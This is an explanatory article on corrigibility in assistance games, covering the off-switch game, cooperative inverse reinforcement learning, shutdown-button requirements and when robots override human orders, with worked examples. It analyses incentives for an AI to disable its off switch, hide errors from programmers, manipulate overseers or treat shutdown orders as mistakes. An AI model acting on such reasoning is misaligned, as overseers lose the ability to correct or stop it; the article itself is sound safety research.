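# Corrigibility in assistance games: when a robot that learns from human actions accepts correction

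## Assistance games and what it means to accept correction

An AI system is corrigible if it accepts correction and shutdown without resisting or evading them, or manipulating the people responsible for them. An assistance game is a mathematical model in which a robot tries to maximise a person's reward without knowing what that reward is, and learns about it from the person's actions. ("Robot" in this literature means any autonomous system, with or without a body.) Some researchers hold that such a robot has a reason of its own to be corrigible. Others think this reason is fragile, or that it only supports something weaker than corrigibility.

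A machine that maximises a fixed objective cannot achieve it once somebody has switched it off, so it has a reason to disable the switch if it can do so easily. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) repeats a remark by Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the paper, that you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead. Nobody has to program in an instinct for survival, because the objective itself gives the machine a reason to stay on. In a 1951 radio address, Alan Turing had imagined people keeping thinking machines subservient by turning off the power at strategic moments, but this reasoning is a reason to doubt that the machines would leave the power switch alone.

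The same argument applies to changing an agent's utility function as well as to switching the agent off. An agent that maximises a utility function U rates every future by U, and a future in which its programmers have replaced U usually scores badly. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) point out in *Corrigibility* that this is true even if the agent understands that its programmers made a mistake and meant to write a different function, and that this understanding only gives it a reason to hide the discrepancy.

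### Four requirements for a shutdown button

Soares and Fallenstein wrote the paper with Eliezer Yudkowsky and Stuart Armstrong. MIRI's *New paper* (2014), the announcement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where three of the four worked, presented corrigibility as a new problem area. To make it tractable they reduced it to a single button that tells the agent to shut down, and asked what an agent's utility function would have to do:

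1. It must give the agent an incentive to shut down if someone presses the button.
2. It must not give the agent an incentive to prevent the press.
3. It must not give the agent an incentive to press the button itself, or to cause the press in some other way.
4. It must give the agent an incentive to build sub-agents and successors only insofar as those also obey shutdown commands.

A fifth item is that the agent should otherwise do its normal job. The paper's informal definition is stricter than this list. Under it, a corrigible agent should preferably help its programmers correct it, should not deceive them, and should tend to repair a broken shutdown button or at least report it. Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, define corrigibility more briefly as following a human overseer's instructions without inappropriately influencing them.

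Satisfying all four requirements at once is difficult. Suppose an agent gets a reward of 10 for doing its job, and the designers add a reward for shutting down when someone presses the shutdown button. If that reward is 4, the agent benefits from keeping people away from the button and will give up some reward to do so. If it is 20, the agent benefits from a press, and if it cannot reach the button itself, it might do deliberate harm to provoke its programmers into pressing it.

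The obvious fix is to give the agent, on shutdown, exactly the utility it would otherwise have expected. This removes the incentives to cause or prevent shutdown in the simplest model, but Soares and colleagues showed that it fails in a richer one. An agent that is fully compensated for shutdown has no reason to care whether shutdown works. If it is writing software to run heavy machinery on a building site, it will not accept even the slightest inconvenience to make the machinery stop on command. It may also have an incentive to press the button after bad luck. Suppose a coin toss is worth 10 to the agent on heads and 0 on tails. If the agent builds an arm that presses the button on tails, the button stays unpressed only on heads, so the compensation for shutdown rises to 10 and the agent values the toss at 10 instead of 5. The paper leaves the problem open.

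### The game

All of those attempts start from an agent that takes its utility function as given and then adjust the function. Assistance games start from an agent that does not know what it should be maximising. The formal object has these parts:

- a set of world states s, with a rule for how the two players' actions move the world from one state to the next;
- a set of actions for the human and a set of actions for the robot;
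- a set Θ of possible goals, one of which, θ, is the person's actual goal, and which only she observes;
- a reward function R(s, human action, robot action; θ), whose value both players receive;
- a prior P₀, the probabilities over starting states and goals before play begins, which both players know;
- a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which can make later rewards count for less.

At each step, both players see the state, act, receive the same reward and see what the other did. The order of moves varies between papers. In the original definition, the players move at the same time. In some later games the human moves first and the robot responds, and in the off-switch game the robot moves first.

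Throughout the game, the robot's objective is to maximise the person's reward, whatever that turns out to be. Only its estimate of that reward changes. A robot that learns from watching someone's mornings that she wants coffee should bring her coffee without coming to want coffee itself.

Fern and Tadepalli (2010) introduced a predecessor of this model, the hidden-goal Markov decision process, in which an assistant sees the world and a person's actions but not her goal. Fern, Natarajan and colleagues (2014) developed the idea in *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance* and tested it on, among other things, a desktop program that offers shortcuts to someone looking for a folder. In this framework, the assistant and the user already share an objective, but the user's behaviour is modelled as a fixed probability for each action given the state and the goal, so she is in effect part of the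 environment.

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models the human as a player in a game with the robot. (Inverse reinforcement learning, or IRL, means inferring a reward function from behaviour.) She can therefore respond to the fact that the robot is learning. She may accept a lower reward now to show the robot what she wants, because a better-informed robot will earn her more later. The shared reward gives her a reason to teach and the robot a reason to learn, so the game doesn't need teaching or learning as separate aims.

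The 2016 paper solves for the best pair of strategies, assuming that the human and robot can coordinate perfectly before the human learns θ. Under this strong assumption, the game reduces to a planning problem for a single imaginary coordinator, and the robot can act on the current state and its current belief about θ, without the history of play. The reduced problem is still large because the coordinator has to choose a human action for every possible goal at once. With three actions and ten goals, there are 59,049 combinations at each step. Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, removed this exponential factor by using the fact that the human already knows everything relevant. They also dropped the requirement that she act perfectly rationally. Lazarski and Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance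 in One Round*, use the model's newer name, assistance game, and mention that it was first called cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, or CIRL.

Soares and colleagues had considered uncertainty about the utility function before the 2016 papers appeared, and doubted that it would make an agent corrigible. They imagine an agent whose task is to maximise the internal satisfaction of all humans, and which does not yet know what satisfies them. Its programmers expect that if it behaves alarmingly, they can express their dissatisfaction and it will change course. But the agent has reason to find out whether opiates or stimulants work better, and it would resist anyone who tried to stop it from drugging people. It is uncertain only about what its designers left open, while their mistake is in what they fixed, which in the notation of the game is Θ or R. The robot learns only by shifting probability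 within Θ, so nothing the person does can count as evidence against Θ or R.

### One update, worked through

The rule for moving it is Bayes' rule. The robot's posterior, its probability for a goal after it has seen a human action a, is

P(θ | a) = P(a | θ) × P(θ) / Σ P(a | θ′) × P(θ′),

where the sum runs over every goal θ′ in Θ. The prior P(θ) comes with the game. The other ingredient, P(a | θ), is a model of the person: how likely she would be to do this if that were her goal. Most of this literature uses the Boltzmann rule,

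P(a | θ) ∝ exp(β × Q(a; θ)),

where Q(a; θ) is how good action a is for goal θ, and β, the rationality parameter, is how reliably she picks the better action. At β = 0 she chooses at random, and as β grows without limit she always chooses the best option. Fisac, Gates and colleagues (2017), in *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment*, take the rule from psychology and econometrics, where it is a common case of the Luce choice rule. Under it, mistakes become exponentially rarer as they become more costly.

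Suppose a desktop assistant like the one above assigns a prior probability of 0.3 to the user wanting her tax return and 0.7 to her wanting her holiday photos. She clicks on Documents, where the tax return is, rather than Pictures. If a click on the right folder is worth 1 to her and a click on the wrong one is worth 0, she clicks correctly with probability exp(β) / (exp(β) + 1). The assistant therefore multiplies its prior odds on the tax return, 3 to 7, by exp(β).

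| β | Chance that she clicks the right folder | Posterior for the tax return | What the assistant opens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.30 | photos |
| 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.41 | photos |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.76 | tax return |
| no limit | 1 | 1 | tax return |

The switch comes at a β of about 0.85. Below that, the assistant sees the click, updates in the right direction, and opens the photos anyway. Nothing has malfunctioned. Given its prior and its view of how often she misclicks, the photos are the better bet, and whether one calls this good service or a failure to listen depends on whether the prior and the β were right. (The calculation also assumes that she clicks for the sake of the task alone. If she clicks partly to inform the assistant, and it expects that, the numbers come out differently.)

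Some older papers define β the other way round. *The Off-Switch Game* and *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) divide by β where the rule above multiplies by it, so 0 means perfectly rational and infinity means random. The β of 2 that Milli and colleagues use in most of their simulations is therefore 0.5 on the scale used here. The value of β also means little without the units of reward, since doubling every reward has the same effect as doubling β in the rule above. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) doesn't use β. Its human picks the best action except for a small probability ε, below 0.01, of picking at random. Her mistakes are equally likely whatever the stakes, whereas under the Boltzmann rule they become less likely as the stakes rise.

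### Waiting, obeying and steering

Words such as "corrigible", "obedient" and "deferential" refer to at least three different quantities in this literature, and the cases below do not all use the same one.

*The Off-Switch Game* uses Δ to measure a robot's incentive to wait. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose its action and let the person decide, and Δ is the value of waiting minus the value of the better alternative. Suppose the assistant, before any click, can open the photos immediately, for a reward of 1 if she wants them and −1 if she does not. If the probability that she wants them is 0.7, acting is worth 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 on average, and switching off is worth 0. If the assistant asks first and she never errs, she lets the photos open only when she wants them, which is worth 0.7 on average. So Δ is 0.7 − 0.4 = 0.3, and the assistant waits. A robot with a positive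 Δ does not disable its off switch, and the off-switch theorem gives the conditions under which Δ stays positive.

Milli and colleagues measure obedience, the probability that the robot does what the person has just ordered. The measure applies to any order, including shutdown, and doesn't account for how the order came about. A robot that talked its owner into giving a convenient order and then followed it would score perfectly on obedience, but would fail the manipulation condition of the 2015 definition.

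Lazarski and Fisac ask whether the person can steer the robot. They call a robot one-step corrigible if, whatever it believed at the start, she has some action that conveys her goal and gets it achieved. This standard is demanding because it has to hold for every prior, but lenient because it covers only the goals in Θ. If the robot doesn't consider that she might want it switched off, it may still guard its off switch even though she can steer it perfectly towards any goal in Θ. None of these measures covers sub-agents, the subject of the fourth requirement from 2015.

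The measures can give different results for the same robot. Suppose the assistant starts with a 0.95 prior that the user wants the photos, β is 2, and each click counts as an order to open something from that folder. A click on Pictures confirms the assistant's expectation. A click on Documents raises the probability that she wants the tax return from 0.05 to only 0.28, so the assistant still opens the photos. If its prior and β are accurate, it follows about 84% of orders, which seems fairly obedient. But a user who wants her tax return can't get it with any click, and the assistant overrides nearly all orders from people whose goals it did not expect.

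## A robot that can disable its off switch

The desktop assistant gained 0.3 by asking before it opened the photos, assuming that its user never errs. *The Off-Switch Game* gives general conditions under which a robot gains by asking. The robot is considering one action, and only the person knows the action's value, U. The robot can act at once, which gives her U, switch itself off, which gives her 0, or propose the action and wait. If it waits, she either lets it go ahead and gets U, or presses the off switch and gets 0.

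In the off-switch game, acting at once covers every way of bypassing the human, including disabling the switch. A robot that books a flight without asking makes the same move as one that cuts the wire to its own switch. In *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017) therefore treat the game as a model of any decision that an agent could leave to a human.

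### The incentive to wait

Let π(U) be the probability that she lets the action go ahead when it is worth U to her. Averaged over the robot's belief about U, waiting is then worth E[π(U) × U] and acting is worth E[U], so the incentive to wait is

Δ = E[π(U) × U] − max{E[U], 0}.

Suppose she is faultless, so that she allows every action that is good for her and stops every action that is bad. Write G for the expected gain (each good outcome times its probability, added up) and L for the expected loss (the same sum for the bad outcomes, without the minus sign). Acting is worth G − L. Waiting is worth G, because she lets all of the good outcomes through and none of the bad ones. If the robot would otherwise have acted, waiting improves matters by L, and if it would otherwise have switched itself off, waiting improves matters by G. So

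Δ = min{G, L}.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove (Theorem 1) that if the human is faultless, waiting for her decision is never worse for the robot than acting at once or switching itself off. Waiting is strictly better whenever the robot gives some probability to the action being good and some to its being bad, even if it is very confident. The human lets the action go ahead only if it is good for her and presses the switch if it is bad, which is also what the robot wants.

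If an action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −8 with probability 0.4, the expected gain G is 6 and the expected loss L is 3.2. Acting without waiting yields 2.8 on average, and waiting for a human who makes no mistakes yields 6, so the advantage of waiting, Δ, is 3.2.

Corollary 1 is about a robot that is certain of U. If U is positive, Δ is −U × (1 − π(U)), the expected loss from her possibly stopping a good action. If U is negative, Δ is U × π(U), the expected loss from her possibly allowing a bad one. The paper prints these two cases the wrong way round, which would make Δ never negative. Neither expression can exceed zero, and each equals zero only if she is certain to choose correctly. A robot that is sure what she wants therefore waits only if she is certain to choose correctly, and even then it gains nothing by waiting. This assumes that she knows nothing the robot doesn't, such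 as a fact about the world that would make the action a disaster.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare Theorem 1 to a standard result about the value of information. In the version that I. J. Good proved in 1967, an agent that maximises expected utility can choose now, or can first make an observation that does not itself reduce its utility. The agent expects to do at least as well by observing first, because it can always ignore what it sees. In the off-switch game, the observation is the human's decision, which reveals whether U is positive or negative. The parallel is not exact, because a robot that waits hands the choice to the human, while Good's agent still makes the choice itself. This difference has no effect if the human never makes mistakes.

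Uncertainty about the reward does not by itself give the robot a reason to leave its off switch working. A robot that cannot learn any more about its reward function behaves exactly as it would if it replaced its distribution over reward functions with the average. For uncertainty to matter, a press of the switch must be evidence about the reward. Suppose that lightning trips the switch with probability 0.4, whatever the action is worth. Waiting is then worth 0.6 × 2.8 = 1.68, which is less than the 2.8 from acting, so the robot has a reason to disable the switch. A faultless human would also press the switch with probability 0.4, but only when the action is bad, so waiting for her is worth 6.

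The same holds for any switch pressed independently of U. If the action goes ahead with probability p, waiting has an expected value of p × E[U], which is never more than the larger of E[U] and 0. At best the robot is indifferent, as in the compensation scheme that Soares and colleagues examined. A robot therefore has no incentive to wait for its overseer if it models her as a random part of the environment, with fixed odds of pressing the switch.

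### How many mistakes the robot will tolerate

Real people press the switch when they shouldn't and fail to press it when they should. If the human in the example errs at rate e in both directions, waiting yields

0.6 × (1 − e) × 10 − 0.4 × e × 8 = 6 − 9.2e.

This is more than 2.8 if e is below about 0.35. In general, the robot waits if her error rate is below min{G, L} / (G + L). This threshold is at most one half and falls as the robot becomes surer of what to do. The table keeps the stakes at +10 and −8 and changes only the robot's confidence.

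| Probability that the action is good | Value of acting | Value of waiting for a faultless human | Δ for a faultless human | Error rate above which the robot stops waiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 2.80 | 6.00 | 3.20 | 0.35 |
| 0.80 | 6.40 | 8.00 | 1.60 | 0.17 |
| 0.95 | 9.10 | 9.50 | 0.40 | 0.04 |
| 0.99 | 9.82 | 9.90 | 0.08 | 0.008 |

When the robot assigns a probability of 0.95 to an action being good for the person, it bypasses her even if she judges correctly nineteen times out of twenty. It does so even though it expects one in twenty such actions to harm her. If its probabilities are accurate, she is better off on average. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of an autonomous car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, where it would be irresponsible to show the child a big red off switch. The car has reliable information about what it should do, and the toddler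 is a poor judge of whether the car is doing it. But the robot makes the same calculation when the overseer is a competent adult and the robot is merely overconfident.

When Δ is negative, the robot may switch itself off without asking the person, rather than resist. It does this if it expects the action to do more harm than good and also doubts the person's judgement.

Wängberg and colleagues separate the two kinds of mistake. In their analysis the robot's decision depends on five numbers: the probability that the action is good, its average value if it is good, its average value if it is bad, and the probability that she decides correctly in each of those cases. If r₊ is the probability that she allows a good action and r₋ the probability that she stops a bad one, waiting is worth

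r₊ × G − (1 − r₋) × L.

(The theorem as printed has r₋ in place of 1 − r₋, but the proof has the correct term.) The robot prefers waiting to acting, which is worth G − L, when (1 − r₊) × G is less than r₋ × L. This means the harm her justified presses prevent has to exceed the value her unjustified presses destroy.

The two kinds of mistake affect the robot's incentives very differently. A person who approves everything gives the robot no reason to disable the switch, since she never presses it, but also no reason to wait for her. A person who catches every bad action but also stops some good ones can give the robot a reason to bypass her. In the example, when the robot is 60% confident, she can stop up to 53% of good actions before it prefers to do so. When it is 95% confident, she can stop only about 4%. A confident robot therefore tolerates a careless overseer much better than an overcautious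 one, which is a problem if one wants the person holding the switch to be cautious.

Wängberg and colleagues get their result by treating a human who makes mistakes as a rational player with a random utility function. Sometimes she maximises her real utility, and otherwise she maximises its negative. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) object in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* that nobody tries to minimise their own utility. That is a fair point about psychology, but when there are only two options, making a mistake means choosing the worse one, so modelling mistakes this way doesn't distort the probabilities.

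A more serious limitation is that the five numbers leave out how her mistakes vary with the stakes. Suppose a good action is equally likely to be worth 1 or 19, and she wrongly stops it half the time when it is worth 1 and never when it is worth 19. She stops a quarter of good actions, so the formula puts the value she keeps at 0.75 × 10 = 7.5, but it is really 9.75. The formula is exact only if, among good actions and among bad ones, her error rate doesn't depend on the size of U. Under the Boltzmann rule, she makes fewer mistakes when the stakes are higher, so a robot that used the five numbers would underrate her and wait less often than it should.

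### A bell-shaped belief

Theorem 2 of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues keeps track of the stakes, at the price of assuming that the robot's belief about U is Gaussian, with mean μ and variance σ². Let C be a correction, meaning that she overrules the robot's best guess: she presses the switch when μ is positive, or lets the action go ahead when μ is negative. Then

Δ = σ² × E[π′(U)] − |μ| × Pr(C),

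where π′(U) is the slope of π, the rate at which she becomes more likely to allow the action as it gets better for her.

The proof uses the fact that, for Gaussian U, E[U × π(U)] equals μ × E[π(U)] + σ² × E[π′(U)]. Subtracting the larger of μ and 0 gives the theorem.

|μ| × Pr(C) is what the robot would expect to lose if something random overruled it as often as the human does. The term σ² × E[π′(U)] can offset this loss, and is what the robot expects to gain because her corrections depend on U. It is large when the robot is very uncertain and she responds strongly to how good the action is. If she doesn't become more likely, on average, to allow the action as U increases, E[π′(U)] is zero or negative, and the robot has no positive incentive to wait, however uncertain it is.

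Suppose the robot's belief about U has mean 3 and standard deviation 3. With a faultless human, the benefit is 0.73 and the cost is 0.48, so Δ is 0.25. Now suppose the human's estimate of U is off by a random amount with a standard deviation of 3, and she decides based on that estimate. The benefit falls to 0.66 and the cost rises to 0.72, so Δ is −0.06 and the robot acts without her. But if the standard deviation of the robot's belief is 9, the benefit of waiting for the same fallible human is 3.24 and the cost is 1.13, so the robot waits.

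The paper models human error with the Boltzmann rule, which for two options gives π(U) = 1 / (1 + exp(−βU)). The average slope is then β × E[π(U) × (1 − π(U))]. It is small if β is small, because the human's choices then hardly depend on U. It is also small if she nearly always makes the same choice, since the robot then learns little from asking.

Wängberg and colleagues drop both the Gaussian belief and the Boltzmann human, which they consider unnatural. Benavoli and colleagues instead have the robot build its belief from data. In their version of the game, the human first reports preferences, for example between risottos with different amounts of butter. The robot estimates her utility function from these, then decides whether to act, do nothing or defer. They find the same pattern as before. If she is rational, the robot never loses by deferring, and if her choices are noisy, it defers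 only if it represents its own uncertainty about her utility.

The paper also compares four ways of estimating the utility function, using 1,000 simulations with 30 noisy preferences each. A robot that kept only its single best estimate, as an ordinary neural network would, never deferred. The other three robots kept some measure of uncertainty and made similar decisions. The proof already implies that the first robot would never defer, so the simulations are mainly useful for showing that a rough approximation of uncertainty is enough. They involved no real people.

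*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) points out that noise in a person's choices can come from options she finds incomparable rather than from carelessness. Systems that learn from human comparisons usually force people to pick a winner, so she may pick one option today and the other tomorrow. A robot that assumes she can rank everything will mistake this for irrationality and have less reason to defer to her than it should.

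### The cost of extra uncertainty

A designer can make a robot more inclined to defer by making it more uncertain than the evidence warrants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues imagine a designer who knows from market research how customers' preferences vary, and whose robot gets a noisy indication of what each customer wants. If the designer has the robot treat this indication as noisier than it is, the robot stays more uncertain and Δ goes up. But the average customer gets the most value when the robot's variance is exactly what correct Bayesian updating would produce, and gets less as the designer adds more.

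Part of the loss comes from deferring to fallible people too often. Suppose the action in the earlier example is good with probability 0.95, and the customer errs 10% of the time. A robot with accurate beliefs acts and earns her 9.1 on average. If its designer made it believe the probability is 0.6, it waits and earns her 8.51. The opposite mistake is worse here. If the true probability is 0.6 and the robot believes it is 0.95, it acts and earns her 2.8, when waiting would have earned her 5.08.

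The other part of the loss comes from choosing what to propose. A robot that has no idea what its customer wants will wait for approval every time, but she may reject everything it suggests. In the paper's simulations, the same amount of deference caused a larger loss when the robot had more actions to choose from. This is discouraging for more capable systems, which usually have more options. Uncertainty about what the customer wants makes a robot easier to correct, but designers can't add it freely because too much makes the robot ineffective.

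The whole analysis also assumes that the person's decision is the robot's only source of information about what she wants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot with other sources might disable the switch, learn from them and then decide for itself.

### Does the robot want to know, and will it hear the truth?

Neth (2025) argues in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* that uncertainty about human preferences is not enough to guarantee that a robot will defer. The robot must also value learning about those preferences and be certain that what it learns is correct.

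Good's theorem applies to agents that maximise expected utility and are certain that they will update by Bayes' rule. Neth doubts that AI agents will satisfy either condition. Designers might want a robot that gives extra weight to worst cases, as many people do, or one that uses ranges of probabilities when evidence is thin. Both kinds of agent sometimes prefer to avoid free information. Exact Bayesian updating is also computationally intractable in general, so a robot could only approximate it. A sophisticated robot would presumably know that its updating might go wrong, and any such doubt, however small, makes refusing free information the better choice in some situations.

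This doesn't undermine Theorem 1 as it stands, because in the original game the person's decision takes effect without the robot having to update on anything. If she is faultless, waiting gives her U when U is positive and 0 when it is negative, so whatever the facts are, waiting is at least as good as acting or switching off. A robot can choose an option that is sometimes better and never worse without having precise probabilities or any particular attitude to risk. Neth accepts in a footnote that the objection depends on how one reads the game, and that it applies if the robot makes a new choice after hearing from the person.

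On that reading, the robot's doubts about itself have much the same effect as its doubts about the person. In the earlier example, if the robot expects to pick the wrong option with probability m after hearing a correct answer, listening is worth 6 − 9.2m, and it prefers not to listen once m exceeds 0.35. But a switch that works without the robot's cooperation would still be worth the full 6, so a robot that distrusts its own updating has a reason to leave such a switch intact. The objection matters most for a robot that can still overrule the person after she answers, which may well describe real systems.

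The problem Neth raises about misleading signals is harder to avoid. Rob, an AI assistant, is considering whether to book an expensive hotel for Alice. He thinks its value to her is equally likely to be anything from −10 to 90. Booking without asking is worth 40 on average, and asking Alice first is worth 40.5 if her answer always reflects her preference. But Rob might mishear her, or she might be lying, deceiving herself or answering strategically. If there is a chance ε that her answer doesn't reflect her preference, asking is worth 40.5 − 41ε, and Rob books without asking once ε exceeds about 1.2%. At any error rate above zero, Rob stops deferring once he is confident enough about what Alice prefers.

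The arithmetic is the same as for the human who errs, so in that respect the objection restates a limit that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had already described. Neth adds that a robot can meet the conditions for valuing information and still prefer not to defer. Rob satisfies every condition of Good's theorem and is willing to listen to Alice, but at an error rate of 2%, deferring to her is worth slightly less than 40. Hearing her answer and then choosing freely is worth exactly 40, because he will book the hotel whatever she says.

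Neth accepts that overruling an answer that is probably mistaken looks acceptable if the robot's prior is reasonable. But the off-switch game was appealing because designers wouldn't need to specify human preferences correctly, since the robot would defer anyway. If deference depends on the robot's prior, they have to get the prior right instead, which Neth presumes is equally hard.

That seems too pessimistic, since the designers only need the robot to keep enough doubt. With stakes of +10 and −8 and a person who errs 1% of the time, the robot waits as long as it gives the bad outcome a probability of at least 1.25%. If she errs 10% of the time, it needs about 12%. Designers can meet a lower bound like this more easily than they can specify exactly what people want. But when the evidence justifies more confidence than the bound allows, they are adding unwarranted uncertainty, which makes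 the robot less useful.

Neth also worries about irreversible actions, and borrows Stuart Russell's example of a plan to stop climate change that permanently turns the sky orange. A larger possible loss makes the robot more willing to ask first. Suppose it is 95% sure that an action is worth +10. If the action would otherwise be worth −8, the robot tolerates a 4% rate of mistaken answers; if it would otherwise be worth −100, the robot tolerates 34%. A robot that changes the sky without asking must think either that people are very unlikely to object or that they would mind only a little. Asking would be the obvious way to find out that it was wrong, but those beliefs make asking seem not worth the risk of a mistaken answer.

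## A robot that decides which orders to follow

In the off-switch game, a robot that waits lets the person decide whether to switch it off. Milli and colleagues instead study a robot that receives a person's order and then decides whether to carry it out. For example, they want a self-driving car to give up control when its owner takes over because it is going too fast in the snow, but not when a child switches on manual mode by accident.

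The model is a supervision POMDP. A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a standard model of an agent that acts without seeing everything that matters. At each step the person orders an action, and the robot performs either that action or a different one. The robot sees the state of the world but not θ, which here is a list of weights. Each action has a list of features, such as its speed or its distance from a wall, and its reward is the sum of the features, each multiplied by the person's weight for it. The robot learns about the weights from her orders, allowing for possible mistakes. Most of the results are for a simplified version, a repeated game in which the robot's actions don't affect later rounds.

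The paper tracks obedience, which is how often the robot does what it is told, and the autonomy advantage, which is the expected reward of what the robot does minus the expected reward of what the person ordered. It writes the autonomy advantage as Δ, which the off-switch paper uses for the value of waiting. A positive Δ therefore favours disobedience in this paper but deference in the off-switch paper.

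### What disobedience is worth

The robot does best by picking the action with the highest expected reward, given all the orders so far. If its prior and its model of the person are correct, its autonomy advantage is never negative, because it can always choose the ordered action. The advantage is positive only if the robot sometimes disobeys, because a robot that follows every order gets only the reward from the ordered actions.

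Suppose a kitchen robot makes coffee or tea each morning. Its owner always prefers the same drink, which is worth 1 to her, and the other is worth 0. The robot starts with no idea which one she prefers. She orders the drink she prefers 88% of the time if her β is 2, and 62% of the time if it is 0.5. The robot's best policy is to make whichever drink she has ordered more often, counting today's order, and to follow today's order if there is a tie.

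| Orders so far | Obedience, β = 2 | Autonomy advantage, β = 2 | Obedience, β = 0.5 | Autonomy advantage, β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.90 | 0.08 | 0.76 | 0.06 |
| 11 | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.66 | 0.18 |
| no limit | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.62 | 0.38 |

Milli and colleagues prove that this pattern is general. As the robot's estimate of θ converges to the truth, its obedience converges to the probability that an order is optimal, and its autonomy advantage converges to the largest possible value. In the limit, the robot follows an order only when it would have taken the same action anyway. A less rational person can gain more from such a robot in the long run, but her orders are worse evidence about θ, so the gain takes longer.

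The optimal robot obeys every order if and only if the person is rational, meaning that she always orders the best action. If she is rational, the robot can rule out every θ under which any of her orders would have been a mistake. Her current order is then the best action under every θ that remains. This rational person is the same faultless human as in the off-switch theorem. If she errs at all, the robot will eventually overrule some of her orders.

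The robot in this model has no information about the world that the person lacks, and its whole advantage comes from averaging out her mistakes. Other work on disobedient machines considers cases where the machine can detect a danger that the person can't. Hornig (2026), in *The Intelligent Disobedience Game*, models such an assistant and finds what he calls safety traps, where the assistant avoids harm indefinitely but never achieves the person's goal. *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience* (2025) argues that how far an agent may override its human teammates should depend on its level of autonomy.

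Averaging also has a drawback that the theorems don't cover, because θ is fixed in the model. If the owner in the example, with a β of 2, comes to prefer tea after a hundred mornings of preferring coffee, the robot will interpret her new orders as mistakes and keep making coffee for roughly another hundred mornings.

### Ignoring the prior

Computing a full posterior over many weights is expensive, so Milli and colleagues also consider robots that use some cheaper estimate of θ and act as if it were true. They favour the maximum-likelihood estimate, the θ that makes the person's orders most probable, with no regard to the prior. (After a single order this estimate doesn't exist, strictly speaking, because larger weights always make the order a little more probable. The paper caps their size.)

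A robot that uses the maximum-likelihood estimate of θ follows the person's first order whenever that order is best for some θ. No robot that acts on an estimate of θ can follow an order that isn't best for any θ, so the maximum-likelihood robot obeys the first order whenever any other robot of this kind would. The optimal robot may disobey a first order that is best for some θ, because a strong enough prior can outweigh the order.

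The maximum-likelihood robot's actions are also unaffected by a wrong β. The probability of an order depends only on β multiplied by the weights θ, so a robot that assumes the person is half as reliable as she is will estimate weights twice as large but rank the actions the same way. The optimal robot's actions do depend on β, because its prior over the size of the weights keeps it from rescaling them freely.

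The desktop assistant from earlier assigned a probability of 0.7 to the user wanting her photos and 0.3 to her wanting her tax return. If her β is 2 but the assistant believes it is 0.5, an otherwise optimal assistant opens the photos whatever she clicks, and is right 70% of the time. A maximum-likelihood assistant opens what she clicked and is right 88% of the time. But if her β really is 0.5, following the click is right only 62% of the time, which is worse than always opening the photos. The maximum-likelihood robot is robust to a wrong β because it ignores the prior, but this also means it wastes the information in a good prior.

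### Missing and surplus features

In the paper's simulations, the person chooses among 10 actions and cares about 10 features. The simulations draw her weights from a standard normal distribution at the start of each episode, and draw the features of every action from the same distribution at every step. Her β is 0.5 in the convention used here. As the theorems predict, a maximum-likelihood robot that knows the right features earns more than a blindly obedient robot and becomes less obedient as it learns.

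Milli and colleagues then varied the number of features in the robot's model from 1 to 20, while the person still cared about the same 10. A robot with extra features was more obedient than one with the correct model, and still eventually reached the maximum autonomy advantage. A robot with missing features was less obedient than it should have been, and its autonomy advantage could be negative, meaning its owner would have been better off with a robot that always obeyed.

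For example, a robot that considers a single feature must favor either as much of it as possible or as little as possible, so only two of the ten actions can rank best. It will refuse nearly four in five of the person's first orders, however sensible they are. A robot with surplus features has more ways to explain an order, and as orders accumulate it learns to give the irrelevant features a weight of zero.

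The paper concludes that designers should err on the side of too many features. This advice is reasonable, but in the simulation the larger set always included all ten of the right features. If a designer adds ten irrelevant features and still omits the one that matters, the robot can more easily fit a wrong explanation to the orders it receives.

The paper also proposes a test for missing features. The robot obeys every order during a burn-in period, which lasts ten orders in the simulation. For each of these orders, it works out whether it would have obeyed if that had been its first order. A maximum-likelihood robot with the right features should nearly always have obeyed. If the share of orders it would have obeyed is not close to one, the robot probably has the wrong features, and it keeps obeying every order permanently. Otherwise, it starts to use its own judgement. In the simulation,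 this robot did better than the plain maximum-likelihood robot when features were missing, and just as well when they weren't.

In the simulation, the test doesn't detect that a robot lacks one of the ten features. Ten random actions described by nine or more features can each be best for some θ, so the robot can explain any single order and passes. On average this does little harm in the simulation, because the person's weights are all of similar size and a robot that learns the other nine correctly still gets about 95% of the attainable reward. Outside the simulation, the missing feature may be the one the person cares about most. The test can also fail if the robot confuses two different actions, and Carey uses such a case to argue that a robot could pass the test and then ignore shutdown orders permanently.

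### Orders to shut down

In this model, the robot treats an order to shut down like any other order, and follows it only if its estimate of θ makes being off the best option. For some sets of actions, no estimate can do that. Milli and colleagues give an example with three actions, whose two features are [−1, −1], [0, 0] and [1, 1]. Whatever the weights are, the first or third action is at least as good as the second, so the robot never follows an order to take the second. The paper makes this point about dominated actions in general, but a designer could easily describe being off as [0, 0], the option that changes nothing. The robot would then treat every shutdown order as a mistake. The off-switch game avoids this problem because it has only one action besides switching off, so being off is best whenever that action is bad.

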